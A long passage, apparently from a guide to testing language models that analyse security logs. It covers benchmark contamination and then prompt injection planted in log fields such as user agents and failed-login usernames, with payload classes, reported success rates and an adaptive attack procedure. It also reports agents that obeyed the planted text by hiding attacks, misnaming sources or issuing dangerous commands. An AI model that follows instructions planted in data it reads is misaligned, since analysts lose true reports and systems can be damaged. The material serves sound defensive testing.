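Results from log parsing, the task of separating the fixed text of a log message (its template) from the values that change, suggest how much the fifth route could matter. *LUNAR* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of labelled templates available to LILAC, a parser that puts labelled examples in the model's prompt. LILAC's average F1 for templates was about 81% when 75% of the templates were available and about 66% when 5% were. The examples are meant to help the model, so the difference is not all leakage. But when the right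 template is already in the store, the model may only need to copy it, so a tester should score those cases separately.

### What leaked answers did in one experiment

Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of the third route, overlap in fine-tuning, on a task that doesn't involve logs. The model had to decide whether a function in a program contains a security flaw. They split each of three public datasets (Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul) into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a language model for code, on the training part of each dataset and recorded its F1 on the test part. They then trained five more models per dataset, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test set to the training data.

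F1 rose almost linearly with the amount of leakage. Leaking 20% of the test set raised it by about 0.08 to 0.11. If the whole gain came from the leaked cases, the score on those cases rose by 0.40 to 0.55, though this is approximate because F1 is not an average over cases. A gain limited to those cases would fit a model that had memorised the leaked answers and learned little else from them.

The experiment doesn't measure the effect of pretraining on public logs. Each model trained on the leaked examples ten times, with the labels in the same form as in the test. In pretraining, a log might appear once among a vast amount of other text, with the explanation of the attack on a different web page. The effect could be much smaller, although a larger model may also retain more from a single exposure. A tester therefore can't correct a score on a log test by subtracting 0.1.

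### Tests for earlier exposure

The simplest test is to show the model the first part of a record and ask for the rest. Evertz and colleagues did this with PrimeVul and seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave each model half of each of 100 commit messages (the notes programmers attach to code changes), along with the project's name and the change's identifier. They did the same with 100 functions. No model completed any of the messages or functions, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a success. The researchers also searched for the projects in the web collections listed in the GPT-3 paper and found none of them.

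Evertz and colleagues call these results strong evidence that leakage is unlikely, which seems too confident. The GPT-3 paper dates from 2020, so its list can't cover what developers collected for later models. A model that can recite up to about 3% of the messages could also plausibly fail all 100 attempts. More importantly, a model might have learned which functions contain flaws without being able to recite any of those functions.

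A study of tables supports this last objection. Many security datasets, including CICIDS2017, are tables with one row per network flow. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, tested eight public tables from other fields. When they asked six models to recite rows from a well-known census table called adult, none reproduced any of the 250 rows correctly. They then replaced recitation with two kinds of multiple-choice question. A completion question hides about a fifth of a row's columns and offers five sets of values for them. An existence question shows five complete rows, only one of which is in the table. For a table of network flows, a completion question might look like this invented one:

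```
Destination port 443, packets sent 14, packets received 11,
duration 118,403 microseconds, bytes sent ?

A) 1,093    B) 2,210    C) 517    D) 31    E) 8,820
```

A model that guesses gets one in five questions right. Each table had 200 questions of each kind. All six models in the final comparison did significantly better than guessing on the adult table and on a list of Titanic passengers. Five did so on a table of credit card customers, and four on the iris flower data. No model did significantly better than guessing on the other four tables or on an artificial control table.

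Silvestri and colleagues also asked the questions about altered copies of each table. In one, they drew each column's values independently, which keeps the mix of values but breaks up the rows. In another, they replaced names and categories with codes, and in a third, they consistently swapped each value for a different one. On the Titanic table, the models still did fairly well on the first copy but much worse on the other two. So their advantage came partly from a general idea of what the columns contain and partly from something tied to the original values.

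They nevertheless count any score significantly better than guessing on the original table as contamination. That threshold is too low for security data, because a model can use general knowledge of networks to rule out some of the answers. In the invented question, for example, 14 packets can't add up to 31 bytes. A tester should suspect exposure only if the model does better on the public table than on a fresh table from a similar network. As Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge, the method can detect contamination but can't rule it out, and it doesn't measure how much contamination has raised a benchmark score. The signs of contamination were generally stronger in larger models, so it may exaggerate a large model's lead over a small one.

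Another test is to show the model some lines without the dataset's name and ask which dataset they come from. A correct answer shows that the model has seen the dataset, or writing about it, but not that it has memorised the labels. The tester also needs to try private logs of the same type, because a model that answers "DARPA" for any list of FreeBSD processes will sometimes be right by chance.

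Likelihood-based tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to each next piece of text, which tend to be higher for text it trained on. Logs are hard to test this way because they are repetitive. After twenty lines of the shop's log, a model that has never seen it can predict most of the twenty-first. It is better to test only the parts that nobody could predict. For example, if a model is given the E3 CADETS log up to the point where `vUgefal` first appears, and assigns that name a high probability, luck is not a credible explanation, because there are about a trillion possible strings of seven upper- or lower-case letters. However, the model could have learned the name from a paper instead of from the log. The test is also impossible with services that don't reveal the probabilities of input text.

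When a developer has published the training data, the tester can search it for long strings from her logs, which is more direct than any of these tests. Few developers of leading models publish it, so Evertz and colleagues recommend choosing models with public information about their training data where possible. They tested models on code, and Silvestri and colleagues used general tables, so neither study measures how much of a security log any model has memorised.

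### Comparing original and altered logs

The tests so far look for exposure but don't show what it does to the score. To estimate that, the tester can score the model on public logs, then rename the machines, users, files and addresses, shift all the times, and score it again. She also needs fresh logs that the model can't have seen, with the same changes, because new names and dates may make any log harder to read. Take these invented scores:

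| Logs | Original | Renamed and time-shifted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Fresh | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

The tester uses the 0.03 fall on the fresh logs to estimate the damage that the changes do by themselves. The rest of the fall on the public logs, 0.14 − 0.03 = 0.11, is consistent with memorisation if several assumptions hold.

The 0.11 is accurate only if the model has not seen the fresh logs and the changes reduce its performance equally on both sets, apart from their effect on memory. The second condition fails if the public logs contain more attack tools whose names reveal their purpose, because renaming these tools removes a clue the model can use without memory. The tester can check for this by repeating the comparison with the attack tools' names unchanged. The changes must also prevent the model from recognising the public logs. If it still recognises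 some of them from the sequence of commands, part of the 0.74 still comes from memory and 0.11 is too low.

Finally, subtracting one fall from the other assumes that a given change lowers a score of 0.88 by as many points as a score of 0.80. If it lowers both by the same proportion instead, the public score should fall to 0.88 × 0.77 / 0.80 = 0.85, which still leaves 0.11 unexplained. The two methods can give quite different answers when the starting scores are further apart.

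The number of cases affects how precisely the tester can measure the effect. Suppose each score is the share of 200 cases that the model got right. On the public logs, renaming turned 34 right answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into right ones. On the fresh logs, it turned 16 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.11 difference between the two drops then runs from about 0.03 to 0.19, so there is some evidence of an effect, but its size is uncertain.

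It takes less work to compare scores on unaltered logs from before and after the training cutoff. Here the gap would be 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08, which could mean either that the older logs leaked or that the newer logs are harder. Evertz and colleagues recommend this comparison when test data spans the cutoff. They write that a significant drop after the cutoff may indicate "the absence of leakage", but they presumably mean its presence.

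### Why low scores and hidden names don't settle the matter

Of the 47 papers in which Evertz and colleagues found actual or likely leakage, only ten discussed it. In HIDBench, Sun and colleagues do address the problem and give three reasons to think the models relied on reasoning rather than memorised answers. The prompts contained no dataset names, attack labels or ground truth. The researchers read through the outputs and saw no evidence that the models had explicitly memorised the ground truth. The models also did much worse on harder data such as DARPA E5.

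Hiding a dataset's name does little to stop a model from recognising the dataset if the logs contain other identifying names. HIDBench keeps file paths, process paths and network addresses in the input, so a model that reads the E3 CADETS log sees `/tmp/vUgefal`, which identifies the attack more precisely than the words "DARPA E3" would. Reading the model's outputs doesn't settle whether it remembers the attack, because it could cite evidence in the log, such as the file's random-looking name, without mentioning the dataset.

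The lower scores on E5 are also compatible with memorisation. Sun and colleagues report in a footnote that two detectors without a language model do worse there too. Average precision falls from 0.66 on E3 to 0.43 on E5 for Orthrus, and from 0.85 to 0.12 for Velox. These detectors learn from earlier logs of the same machines, so they can't have learned the answers from web pages. E5 is therefore probably harder, which would lower the language models' scores whether or not memorisation had raised them on E3. If people have also written less about E5, memorisation would help less there, lowering the scores further.

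In log parsing, a model that does better when it can compare messages may still have memorised the templates. LUNAR, which was tested on 14 public datasets, and *Stronger, Cheaper and Demonstration-Free Log Parsing with LLMs* (Xiao, Le and Zhang, 2024), which used 16, both start from the observation that models often parse a single message badly but do better when they can compare several similar ones. The extra messages could be helping the model retrieve a template it had memorised. However, a model that has memorised the templates may never have seen the test set. The fixed text of a log message comes from the program's source code, which the model may have read if the software is open source, as Spark is.

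One wrong answer is weak evidence that a model can't produce the right one. Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for the template of one Spark message. It answered correctly with no worked examples, wrongly after one example, and correctly after a different one. A tester who had tried only the unhelpful example could have concluded that the model couldn't produce the template.

Low scores limit the possible inflation, because leakage can't add more than 0.25 to a score of 0.25. Leaked answers normally raise scores, so leakage doesn't undermine the conclusion that models do badly on the Cyber Defense Benchmark. It could still distort a ranking, because one model may score 0.25 and another 0.20 on the same dataset only because the first was trained on more text about it.

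### Remedies and how they fail

| Remedy | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logs recorded after the training cutoff | New recordings and labels for each generation of models | The attacks copy published scripts, or later training used newer text |
| Private test set | Outsiders can't check the labels | Somebody leaks it, or a model provider keeps and trains on the prompts |
| Chronological split | Less freedom to balance the training and test data | The same events recur later, and pretraining exposure remains |
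| Marker strings | Very little | Developers ignore them, or copies of the data lose them |
| Renaming and time-shifting | A program that changes every name and time consistently | Commands and sequences of events remain recognisable |

Fresh logs are the strongest of these remedies, but they may still contain material the model has already seen. If the tester follows the public instructions in Atomic Red Team, her log will have new times and names but the same commands as thousands of web pages, so she needs to vary the attacks as well. She also has to run every model again on the new logs, since scores on different logs aren't comparable.

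Keeping a test private makes its labels harder to correct. Researchers found the errors in CICIDS2017 because the packet recordings were public. A tester can compromise by publishing some cases with their raw evidence and keeping the rest for scoring. Cheng and colleagues also list encryption, access controls and regular rotation of the test data as safeguards. Encryption keeps web crawlers from reading a public file, but anyone with the key can repost the contents. Before sending private cases to a commercial model, the tester should check whether the provider may train on them.

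None of this stops an agent from looking up an answer during the test. In *Introducing dfbench v1*, the security company depthfirst describes precautions for its own code-auditing test that would also suit tests on logs. It turns off network access, removes references that would reveal the known flaw or its fix, and keeps the scored examples private. But analysts routinely look up suspicious addresses, which an agent can't do without network access. The tester can instead supply saved results from a lookup service, after removing any that mention the test dataset.

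A chronological split matters only when the tester trains or adapts a model on logs. In *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) adapted models on the earlier part of three public log collections, from two supercomputers and the HDFS file system, and tested them on the later part. Prompting without examples gave an average F1 of 0.58, while LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, gave 0.99. Most of that performance evidently came from training on the same system's logs, so any overlap between the two parts could greatly affect the scores.

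Splitting by time keeps the model from training on logs later than the ones it is tested on, but a nightly job can still write the same messages in both the training and test data. The shop test would have the same problem if the tester ran all ten attack scripts on each of five days and kept the fifth day for testing, because every test attack would have four earlier copies in the training data. She should keep all runs of a script on the same side of the split. No split can remove what the model saw in pretraining, which may have included all three public collections that Li and colleagues used.

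A marker string is a long random code that the tester puts in every file of the dataset so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training. If a model can complete the code from its first half, it has almost certainly trained on something that contained the code. Failing to complete it doesn't rule out training on the dataset, because the model may have seen a copy without the marker, such as a converted spreadsheet. The tester has to remove the marker from the logs she shows the model, because it would reveal that this is a test.

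Renaming and time-shifting let a tester reuse existing recordings, as Chona and colleagues did for the Cyber Defense Benchmark. This invented record shows what can survive such changes:

```
original  2020-05-04 02:55:56  WS5   maria  powershell.exe -enc SQBFAFgA...
altered   2026-09-14 02:55:56  FIN3  tomas  powershell.exe -enc SQBFAFgA...
```

The date has moved by a whole number of weeks, so the event still happens in the early hours of a Monday. Any other shift might turn office work into night-time activity. But the encoded command is unchanged, and if it is long enough, it identifies the recording on its own. It may also contain the old machine name. The program that alters the logs therefore has to decode such commands, replace the names inside them and encode them again. Software versions can be a problem too, since a browser from 2020 looks odd in a log from 2026.

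The altered logs can also leak. The Cyber Defense Benchmark's simulator is deterministic, so the same settings always produce the same logs. If someone publishes those logs with the answers, a later model can learn the altered names as easily as the originals. The tester should therefore choose different names and dates for each release.

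## Planting adversarial text in log fields

Even a log that no model has seen can contain text written for a model to read. A model that catches 80% of attacks in unaltered logs may catch far fewer once attackers write instructions into fields such as the user agent. To find out whether it does, testers have to plant such text themselves. They first need to decide which fields the simulated attacker can write to, how much of the attacker's text reaches the model, and what the attacker wants the model to do.

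### Who can write to which field

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) assume an attacker who can send traffic to the defender's public services but has no password, can't reach the internal network and can't change a log after the system has written it. The attacker knows that a language model reads the logs at some point, but doesn't know its instructions.

Other tests give the attacker a better position. In *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), the attacker is an ordinary user of an application, who can write to the log by entering something that causes an error, because error messages usually include the input that caused them. In Nakajima's Black Hat Asia 2026 talk, *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, the attacker has already taken over a Windows machine.

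| Log | Attacker-controlled field | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Request line, referrer, user agent | The ability to send a request |
| Firewall | The same fields of a blocked request | A request that the firewall rejects |
| SSH (remote login) | Attempted username | One failed login |
| Windows sign-in failures | Account name, domain | One failed sign-in over the network |
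| DNS (name lookups) | The name looked up | A way to cause a lookup |
| Application errors | The input that caused the error | An ordinary user's access |
| Error-collection services | The whole error report | A key, which some websites expose in their public code |
| Software build output | Messages from third-party packages | Control of a package that the build uses |
| List of scheduled tasks | A task's command-line arguments | Control of the machine |
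| Record of outgoing web traffic | Headers of the reply | A server that the machine contacts |

Text from a blocked attack can still reach the log. Cloudflare's firewall records blocked requests word for word, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. The keys to error-collection services are also easy to find. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reported in August 2026 that the security company Tenet had found more than 2,700 exposed keys for one service and nearly 2,400 for another.

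### How much of the text gets through

A payload (the planted text) may pass through several programs between the attacker and the model, and any of them can shorten, encode or drop it. In the shop's log, spaces in the request line arrive as `+` or `%20`, while the user agent can contain ordinary spaces. Encoding alone doesn't make a payload harmless. In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, first published in September 2025, a consultant at the security company LevelBlue describes joining the words of his payloads mostly with underscores, and the models still followed them.

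Documented length limits are also unreliable. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, a follow-up post from 2026, covers failed Windows sign-ins. The consultant found documentation that limited usernames to 20 characters, but Windows logged all 120 characters he entered as the username and another 120 in the domain field. Microsoft decided that this did not need an immediate fix. Software can also change between test runs, so the tester should record the version of every program that handles the log. For example, the AI assistant OpenClaw used to write certain request headers straight into its own logs, but PointGuard AI describes an update that cleans or shortens them.

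She should send each payload through the real system once and check the output. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, does this with a large company's systems. It catalogues the attacker-controlled fields that end up in a production log database, then tests whether text in each field reaches the models that read the database and influences them.

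Many systems search the log for entries that resemble the analyst's question and give the model only those. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* measures this search step separately. The project's researchers planted text in user-agent fields to make a summary direct analysts to the attacker's email address. They tested five small open models from 2024 or earlier, with 250 runs in each of nine conditions. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack worked.

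| Logs in the collection | One planted log | Several planted logs | One planted log worded like a security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% (always retrieved) | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% (always retrieved) |

Four of the nine conditions have a success rate of zero, but in two of those the search never passed the planted log to the model, so they don't measure the model's resistance. Leaving out these two raises the overall success rate from 16.1% to 20.7%. The attack succeeded most often when the collection held only ten logs, which is a realistic number after an analyst has filtered for suspicious events.

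To check whether the payload reached the model, the tester can save the exact prompt for each run and search it for the payload. She can then calculate the attack's success rate for the whole system and separately for the runs where the payload arrived intact. If a system splits logs into chunks and counts one flagged chunk as a detection, as in AuditBench, an attacker who wants to hide would need a payload in every chunk that the model would otherwise flag.

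### What the attacker wants

An attacker who wants to hide succeeds if the model calls the attack benign, omits it from a summary or advises against acting on it. Evaluators can score this using only the ground truth labels.

A payload that alters a fact needs a more detailed answer key. In LevelBlue's web server and SSH demonstrations, the summary gave a false source address. In the Windows demonstration, it also named the payroll department's computer as the source of the failed sign-ins, which could send an analyst to the wrong machine. A test that only checked whether the summary mentioned a failed sign-in would mark that answer correct, so the tester has to record the right address, machine, account and time for each case. LevelBlue does not name the models and gives only one response for each payload, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

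The third aim is to provoke a harmful action, which is possible only if the system can act. In Tenet's demonstration, the user-agent field of a blocked request contained text imitating a security scanner's report of a fault in the company's DNS settings. An AI agent asked to review and fix errors then changed the settings to fix the supposed fault, which allowed the attacker to reroute the company's web traffic and email. To score this, the tester needs a list of permitted actions and a simulated environment where any other action does no damage.

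Some attackers want the analysis to stop. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a malicious Mac program, probably North Korean, that contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and failed operations. SentinelLABS believes the messages are meant to make a model abandon or refuse its analysis. A test that discards unanswered cases would leave out every case in which this attack succeeded.

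### Classes of payload

The first four classes in this table follow Pandey and Bhujang's classification, with plainer names for three of them. The last two come from Shah's tests and from the Mac program.

| Class | How it tries to influence the model |
|---|---|
| Direct override | Tells the model to disregard its instructions |
| False authority | Claims to come from someone the model should trust, such as a security manager |
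| Forged structure | Imitates the markers around the log, so that the log seems to end and a finished verdict to follow |
| Disguised encoding | Makes an instruction look like encoded data |
| Operational disguise | Presents a harmful command as the documented fix for an error |
| False malfunction | Imitates error messages to make the model give up |

One payload can combine several classes. For example, Nakajima's payload closes the brackets around the data that a forensic tool returns, then adds text written as an order from an administrator.

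Published evidence from real malware involves text in program files, meant for a model that inspects the program, rather than text in log fields. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports a direct override in an unfinished Windows program. The researchers tried it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued with the analysis. SentinelLABS does not report testing whether the 38 messages in the Mac program work. These cases are evidence that malware authors have started to write for AI analysts and have moved beyond the simplest class, but not that anyone has hidden a real attack this way.

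### Results from *Poisoning the Watchtower*

Pandey and Bhujang compared four classes of payload on the same kinds of log. For each of three tasks, they generated 120 malicious artificial log records, with attacks such as SQL injection and password guessing, and 80 benign ones. They appended a payload to one randomly chosen attacker-controlled field in each malicious record. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then classified each record, summarised it or recommended a response, depending on the task.

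They repeated this with four levels of defence. The first was the prompt alone. The second put tags around each field and told the model that field values were data, not instructions. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the tags but replaced the filter with a restriction on the output, such as a choice of three labels. Four classes, three tasks and four defences make 48 conditions. The table gives the percentage of malicious records for which each attack succeeded.

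| Task and payload class | Bare prompt | Tagged fields | Tags and filter | Tags and restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: direct override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classification: false authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Classification: forged structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary: direct override | 7 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Summary: false authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary: forged structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
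| Recommendation: direct override | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Recommendation: false authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Recommendation: forged structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

Disguised encoding failed in all 12 conditions that used it. However, Pandey and Bhujang only put a prefix in front of a readable instruction, so they didn't test text that the model has to decode.

The 96% for summaries is the most worrying result, because a summary can fail without containing anything false. The scoring counts a summary as a success for the attacker if it leaves out the attack, repeats the planted verdict or ends with an unjustified "benign". A monitoring program that looked only for the word "benign" would miss summaries that simply leave out the attack. The scoring is a little unclear, because the paper's table records no explicit benign labels in any of the forged-structure summaries, yet the example summary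 that Pandey and Bhujang print says the record "has been classified as benign".

They also built a simulator that, instead of running a language model, draws each outcome at rates taken from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of attacks with the bare prompt, but the actual figure for GPT-4o-mini was 0%. It was nearly exact for forged structure in summaries, at 95%. Across all conditions, the correlation between simulated and measured rates was only 0.22 for classification, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations, so published success rates were a poor substitute for running the model.

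### What the design leaves open

The tables include no run without payloads, so some of the 17% of attacks that forged structure suppressed in classification may be attacks that GPT-4o-mini would have missed anyway. The zeros for disguised encoding are some evidence against this, since the model missed no attacks of the same kinds when those payloads were present. But an obvious instruction to ignore the rules may itself make a model suspicious. GPT-4o-mini might, for example, miss 15% of these attacks in clean records and none when a clumsy payload draws attention to them. The results don't show whether the model would catch these attacks without a payload or catches them because of it, and the same doubt applies to the 0% for direct overrides.

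Since only malicious records contain payloads, a payload also reveals the label. A program that searched for the planted phrases could classify all 200 records correctly without examining the attacks. A language model that labels any record with strange text malicious would appear to resist manipulation very well, but would also flag every harmless customer with an odd user agent. Pandey and Bhujang included the 80 benign records to catch defences that call everything malicious, but don't publish the results for those records, so readers can't tell whether a defence prevented suppression or just made the model more likely to call any record malicious.

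The effect of restricting the output is hard to explain. False-authority attacks succeeded 33% of the time with restricted output and 15% of the time with tags alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having to choose between two answers makes the model more likely to choose "benign". But their paper describes three labels and a restriction applied after the model had answered, so the step that converted its answers into labels could also be responsible.

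The main results have 95% confidence intervals of about 7 to 9 percentage points either way. Even a result of 0 out of 120 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. These intervals account for chance differences between records, but not for differences between wordings of the planted text. If a tester pastes the same false claim of authority into 120 records, the result applies only to that claim, and another claim could do much better or worse.

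### The matched design

A better design starts with pairs of records that differ only in what the tester wants to study. She can build them from the shop's example record, here without the fields that stay the same:

```
attack   GET /products?id=7%27+UNION+SELECT...   Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) [TEXT]
benign   GET /products?id=7                      Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) [TEXT]
```

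She makes three versions of each record. In the clean version, `[TEXT]` is empty. In the injected version, it is a payload, and in the control version, it is harmless text of the same length, such as part of a product description. She puts each version back into its ten-minute window and asks the model about the windows separately, so that it never sees two versions together. Suppose she does this with 50 attack windows and 100 benign ones, using a payload that says the traffic is authorised:

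| Windows that the model calls "attack" | Clean | Harmless text | Injected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 attack windows | 40 | 43 | 16 |
| 100 benign windows | 10 | 18 | 6 |

The clean column measures ordinary recognition, with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10. Adding harmless but strange text to the user agent is enough to make the model call more windows "attack" in both rows. The harmless text and the payload are about equally long and strange, so comparing their columns isolates the effect of the payload's content. In the attack row, that content reduces the number of windows called "attack" from 43 to 16.

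If the tester had run only the injected attack windows, as Pandey and Bhujang did, she would have reported that the payload suppressed 34 of 50 attacks, or 68%. But the model misses ten attacks in clean windows, so the payload lowered the number of detections by 24. Comparing only the clean and injected columns would also hide that any odd text makes the model more likely to flag a window, an effect the payload had to overcome.

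The tester should keep the result for each window as well as the totals, because some windows may change from "benign" to "attack" while others change the other way. The calculation of resistance starts from these individual changes.

The harmless text has to suit the class of payload. For false authority, a good second control is text that uses security vocabulary but contains no request, such as a legitimate scanner's self-description. For forged structure, the control should contain the same brackets and tags in a meaningless order. If the model also fails on the scrambled tags, it is probably failing to detect where the log ends, and changing the input format may help more than warning the model about false instructions.

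Some fields are harder to edit than the user agent. Adding text to the requested address could make the server return an error page, which would change the status code and the response size. The tester should send those requests to her private server and use the log it produces, rather than typing the text into an existing line.

### Controls in the cloud log tests

Shah's benchmark, *LogJack*, has some of these controls. It contains 32 logs and other cloud records with planted commands and ten that have realistic errors but no injection. In April 2026, he gave them to eight models acting as debugging agents and ran each record five times. The agents could issue commands, which the test software intercepted and classified without running them. These are results for four of the models when the prompt said that they could investigate and fix problems:

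| Model | Planted records: issued the planted command | Planted records: issued any dangerous command | Control records: issued any dangerous command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on the control records, which had no planted text, as on the planted ones. The 15.6% is therefore not evidence that planted text made it more dangerous overall, although it did sometimes issue the planted command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 31 of 160 runs on planted records and in none of the 50 control runs, so the planted text probably influenced it. None of those commands was the planted one, so a test that counted only exact matches would have recorded no failures.

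The controls are ten different records rather than copies of the 32 with the injection removed, so some of these differences may come from the logs. Some controls are reports of solved incidents that still list the commands used, and a model that repeats those commands is dangerous even without an attacker. Matched copies would separate the two problems.

When Shah's prompt told the models to report their findings but not carry out fixes, GPT-4o's rate for planted commands fell from 52.5% to 0%, while Llama's was still 30%. Results for agents that may act and agents that only report therefore shouldn't be used interchangeably.

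### Harmless activity with planted text

In the matched design, the model classified only 6 of the 100 benign windows as "attack" when the payload was present, fewer than when the windows were clean. This lowers its false positive rate against the original labels, but the likely cause is that the model followed the payload's text describing the traffic as authorised.

The opposite behaviour also gets the wrong score. If a better model notices the payload in a benign window and answers "attack", the scoring program counts a false positive, because the activity in the window is an ordinary purchase. Yet customers' browsers don't normally send instructions to language models, and an analyst would want to know that somebody is trying to instruct one. Relabelling these windows "attack" doesn't solve the problem. The tester defined an attack as an attempt to read or change data without permission,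 so a model that had learned to look for payloads would get credit for recognising database attacks that never happened.

She therefore needs a separate label for *attempted manipulation*, and has to ask the model two questions.

| Activity | Text in the user agent | Attack on the shop? | Attempted manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database attack | None or harmless | Yes | No |
| Database attack | Payload | Yes | Yes |
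| Ordinary purchase | None or harmless | No | No |
| Ordinary purchase | Payload | No | Yes |

A model that answers "no attack, attempted manipulation" for a purchase with a payload is now fully correct, and one that follows the payload's instructions gets the second answer wrong. If her system can give only one answer, she should report these windows separately instead of adding them to the false positive rate.

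The label should describe the text, not the person whose IP address appears beside it, because an attacker can publish a link with a payload in the URL, and every customer who clicks on it then sends the payload to the shop. Some harmless records also look like manipulation. For example, a bookshop customer might search for a sentence quoted in a book on prompt injection. The tester can include a few such records and label them "no" in the second column if she writes down the rule she used.

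Asking a model about manipulation warns it, which can change the result. She should run part of the test with only the first question to measure the warning's effect. She also shouldn't assume that a model that notices a payload will handle it safely. Across the runs on planted records in Shah's test, Claude Opus 4.6 detected the injection in 80% and issued a dangerous command in 15.6%, and some runs may have included both. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest.

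### Attackers who adapt

All the tests described so far use a fixed list of payloads, but a real attacker can discard the ones that fail. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, the average success rate falls from 26.6% with the bare prompt to 11.8% with restricted output, but that average includes two classes that rarely work. An attacker who knows which class works best for each task would use only that one.

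| Defence | Average over all four classes | Average using the best class for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 27% | 68% |
| Tagged fields | 17% | 43% |
| Tags and filter | 13% | 26% |
| Tags and restricted output | 12% | 30% |

If the three tasks count equally, this attacker's success rate is about twice the average with tags and filter, and about 2.5 times the average at the other three levels of defence. The filter also does slightly better than restricted output against this attacker, though slightly worse on average, and both gaps are small enough to be chance. The right-hand column covers only the classes that Pandey and Bhujang thought of, and excludes attackers who watch the model's responses and revise their text.

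Results for the same model can differ widely between payload lists, so a 0% success rate on one list doesn't rule out a high rate on another. Shah's 32 payloads never got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to issue a planted command in 160 runs, while SC Media reports that Tenet's firewall payload succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the same model. The two tests used different agents, tools and definitions of success, and Tenet promotes its own protective tool for agents, so the payload may explain only part of the gap.

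Well-known payloads make particularly misleading tests because developers train models and filters to recognise them. GPT-4o resisted one of Shah's obvious payloads in all five runs but obeyed one disguised as a standard repair procedure in all five. Text that fitted the incident also worked better than crude commands in *OpenSec*. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions caught 1 of Shah's 32 payloads inside the logs, and Google's caught none. Both caught the same payloads when he submitted them without the surrounding log, so a tester who checks a filter on bare payloads will greatly overestimate its protection.

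The wording of the analyst's prompt also affects whether an attack works. Nakajima ran one hiding attack 50 times with each of four prompts. Against the model Qwen3-235B, it never worked with a detailed prompt that demanded a fixed output format, but it worked in 98% to 100% of runs with three more casual prompts. Nakajima credits the fixed format, although the detailed prompt also listed what to look for. With that same prompt, the attack still worked in 12% of runs on another model. An attacker can't choose the analyst's prompt but can look for a payload that works with many prompts, and the tester should do the same.

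If each of ten different payloads has an independent 10% chance of provoking a harmful action, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An attacker who wants to hide gains less from repeated attempts on the live system, because each failure may raise an alarm, but he can practise on his own copy of an open model, or through a paid account with a commercial one, without the shop seeing his failures. Shah cites research by Zhan and colleagues (2025) in which attacks adapted to each of eight defences got past all eight.

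The tester can add an adaptive stage like this:

1. Decide what the attacker knows, such as the model's name but not the prompt, and how many attempts he gets.
2. Set aside some attack windows for practice and keep the rest for scoring, with all runs of one attack script on the same side.
3. Let a person or another language model write payloads, see the system's answers on the practice windows and revise the payloads until the attempts run out.
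4. Choose the best payload in each class and run it once on the scoring windows, together with the clean and harmless versions.
5. Repeat the search from the start whenever the model, the prompt or a defence changes.

Scoring on separate windows keeps the tester from overstating the attack's success rate. If 20 payloads all have a true success rate of 10% and the tester tries each on 50 windows, the best will typically succeed on about nine windows, or 18%, by luck alone. On new windows, its rate should fall to about 10%.

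A tester should publish the attack's success rate after, for example, 10, 50 and 200 attempts, along with who or what wrote the payloads. If the rate is still rising at the last attempt, the search stopped too early to estimate what a patient attacker could achieve. Even if it has levelled off near zero, an attacker with different ideas might still succeed.

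## Running the model and turning its answers into counts

The tester sends each case to the model, and a program compares the replies with the labels to count true and false positives and negatives. The tester needs rules for handling replies other than "attack" or "benign", because models also answer in full sentences, leave out fields, refuse, or run out of time. She also needs a rule for logs that are too long to fit into one prompt. These rules can change the score as much as the choice of model does.

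### A space instead of an underscore

Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, scored the same 50 replies twice, changing only the parser, the program that finds the threat type and severity in each reply. Threat accuracy was 0% the first time and 76% the second. The replies came from TinyLlama-1.1B, a very small open model that they had fine-tuned on 450 labelled log entries to name both fields. The strict parser searched for the field names used in the training examples, ignoring capitalisation.

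| Field | Strict parser searches for | Model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | `SEVERITY` | `Severity:` | The names match, and the parser reads the value |
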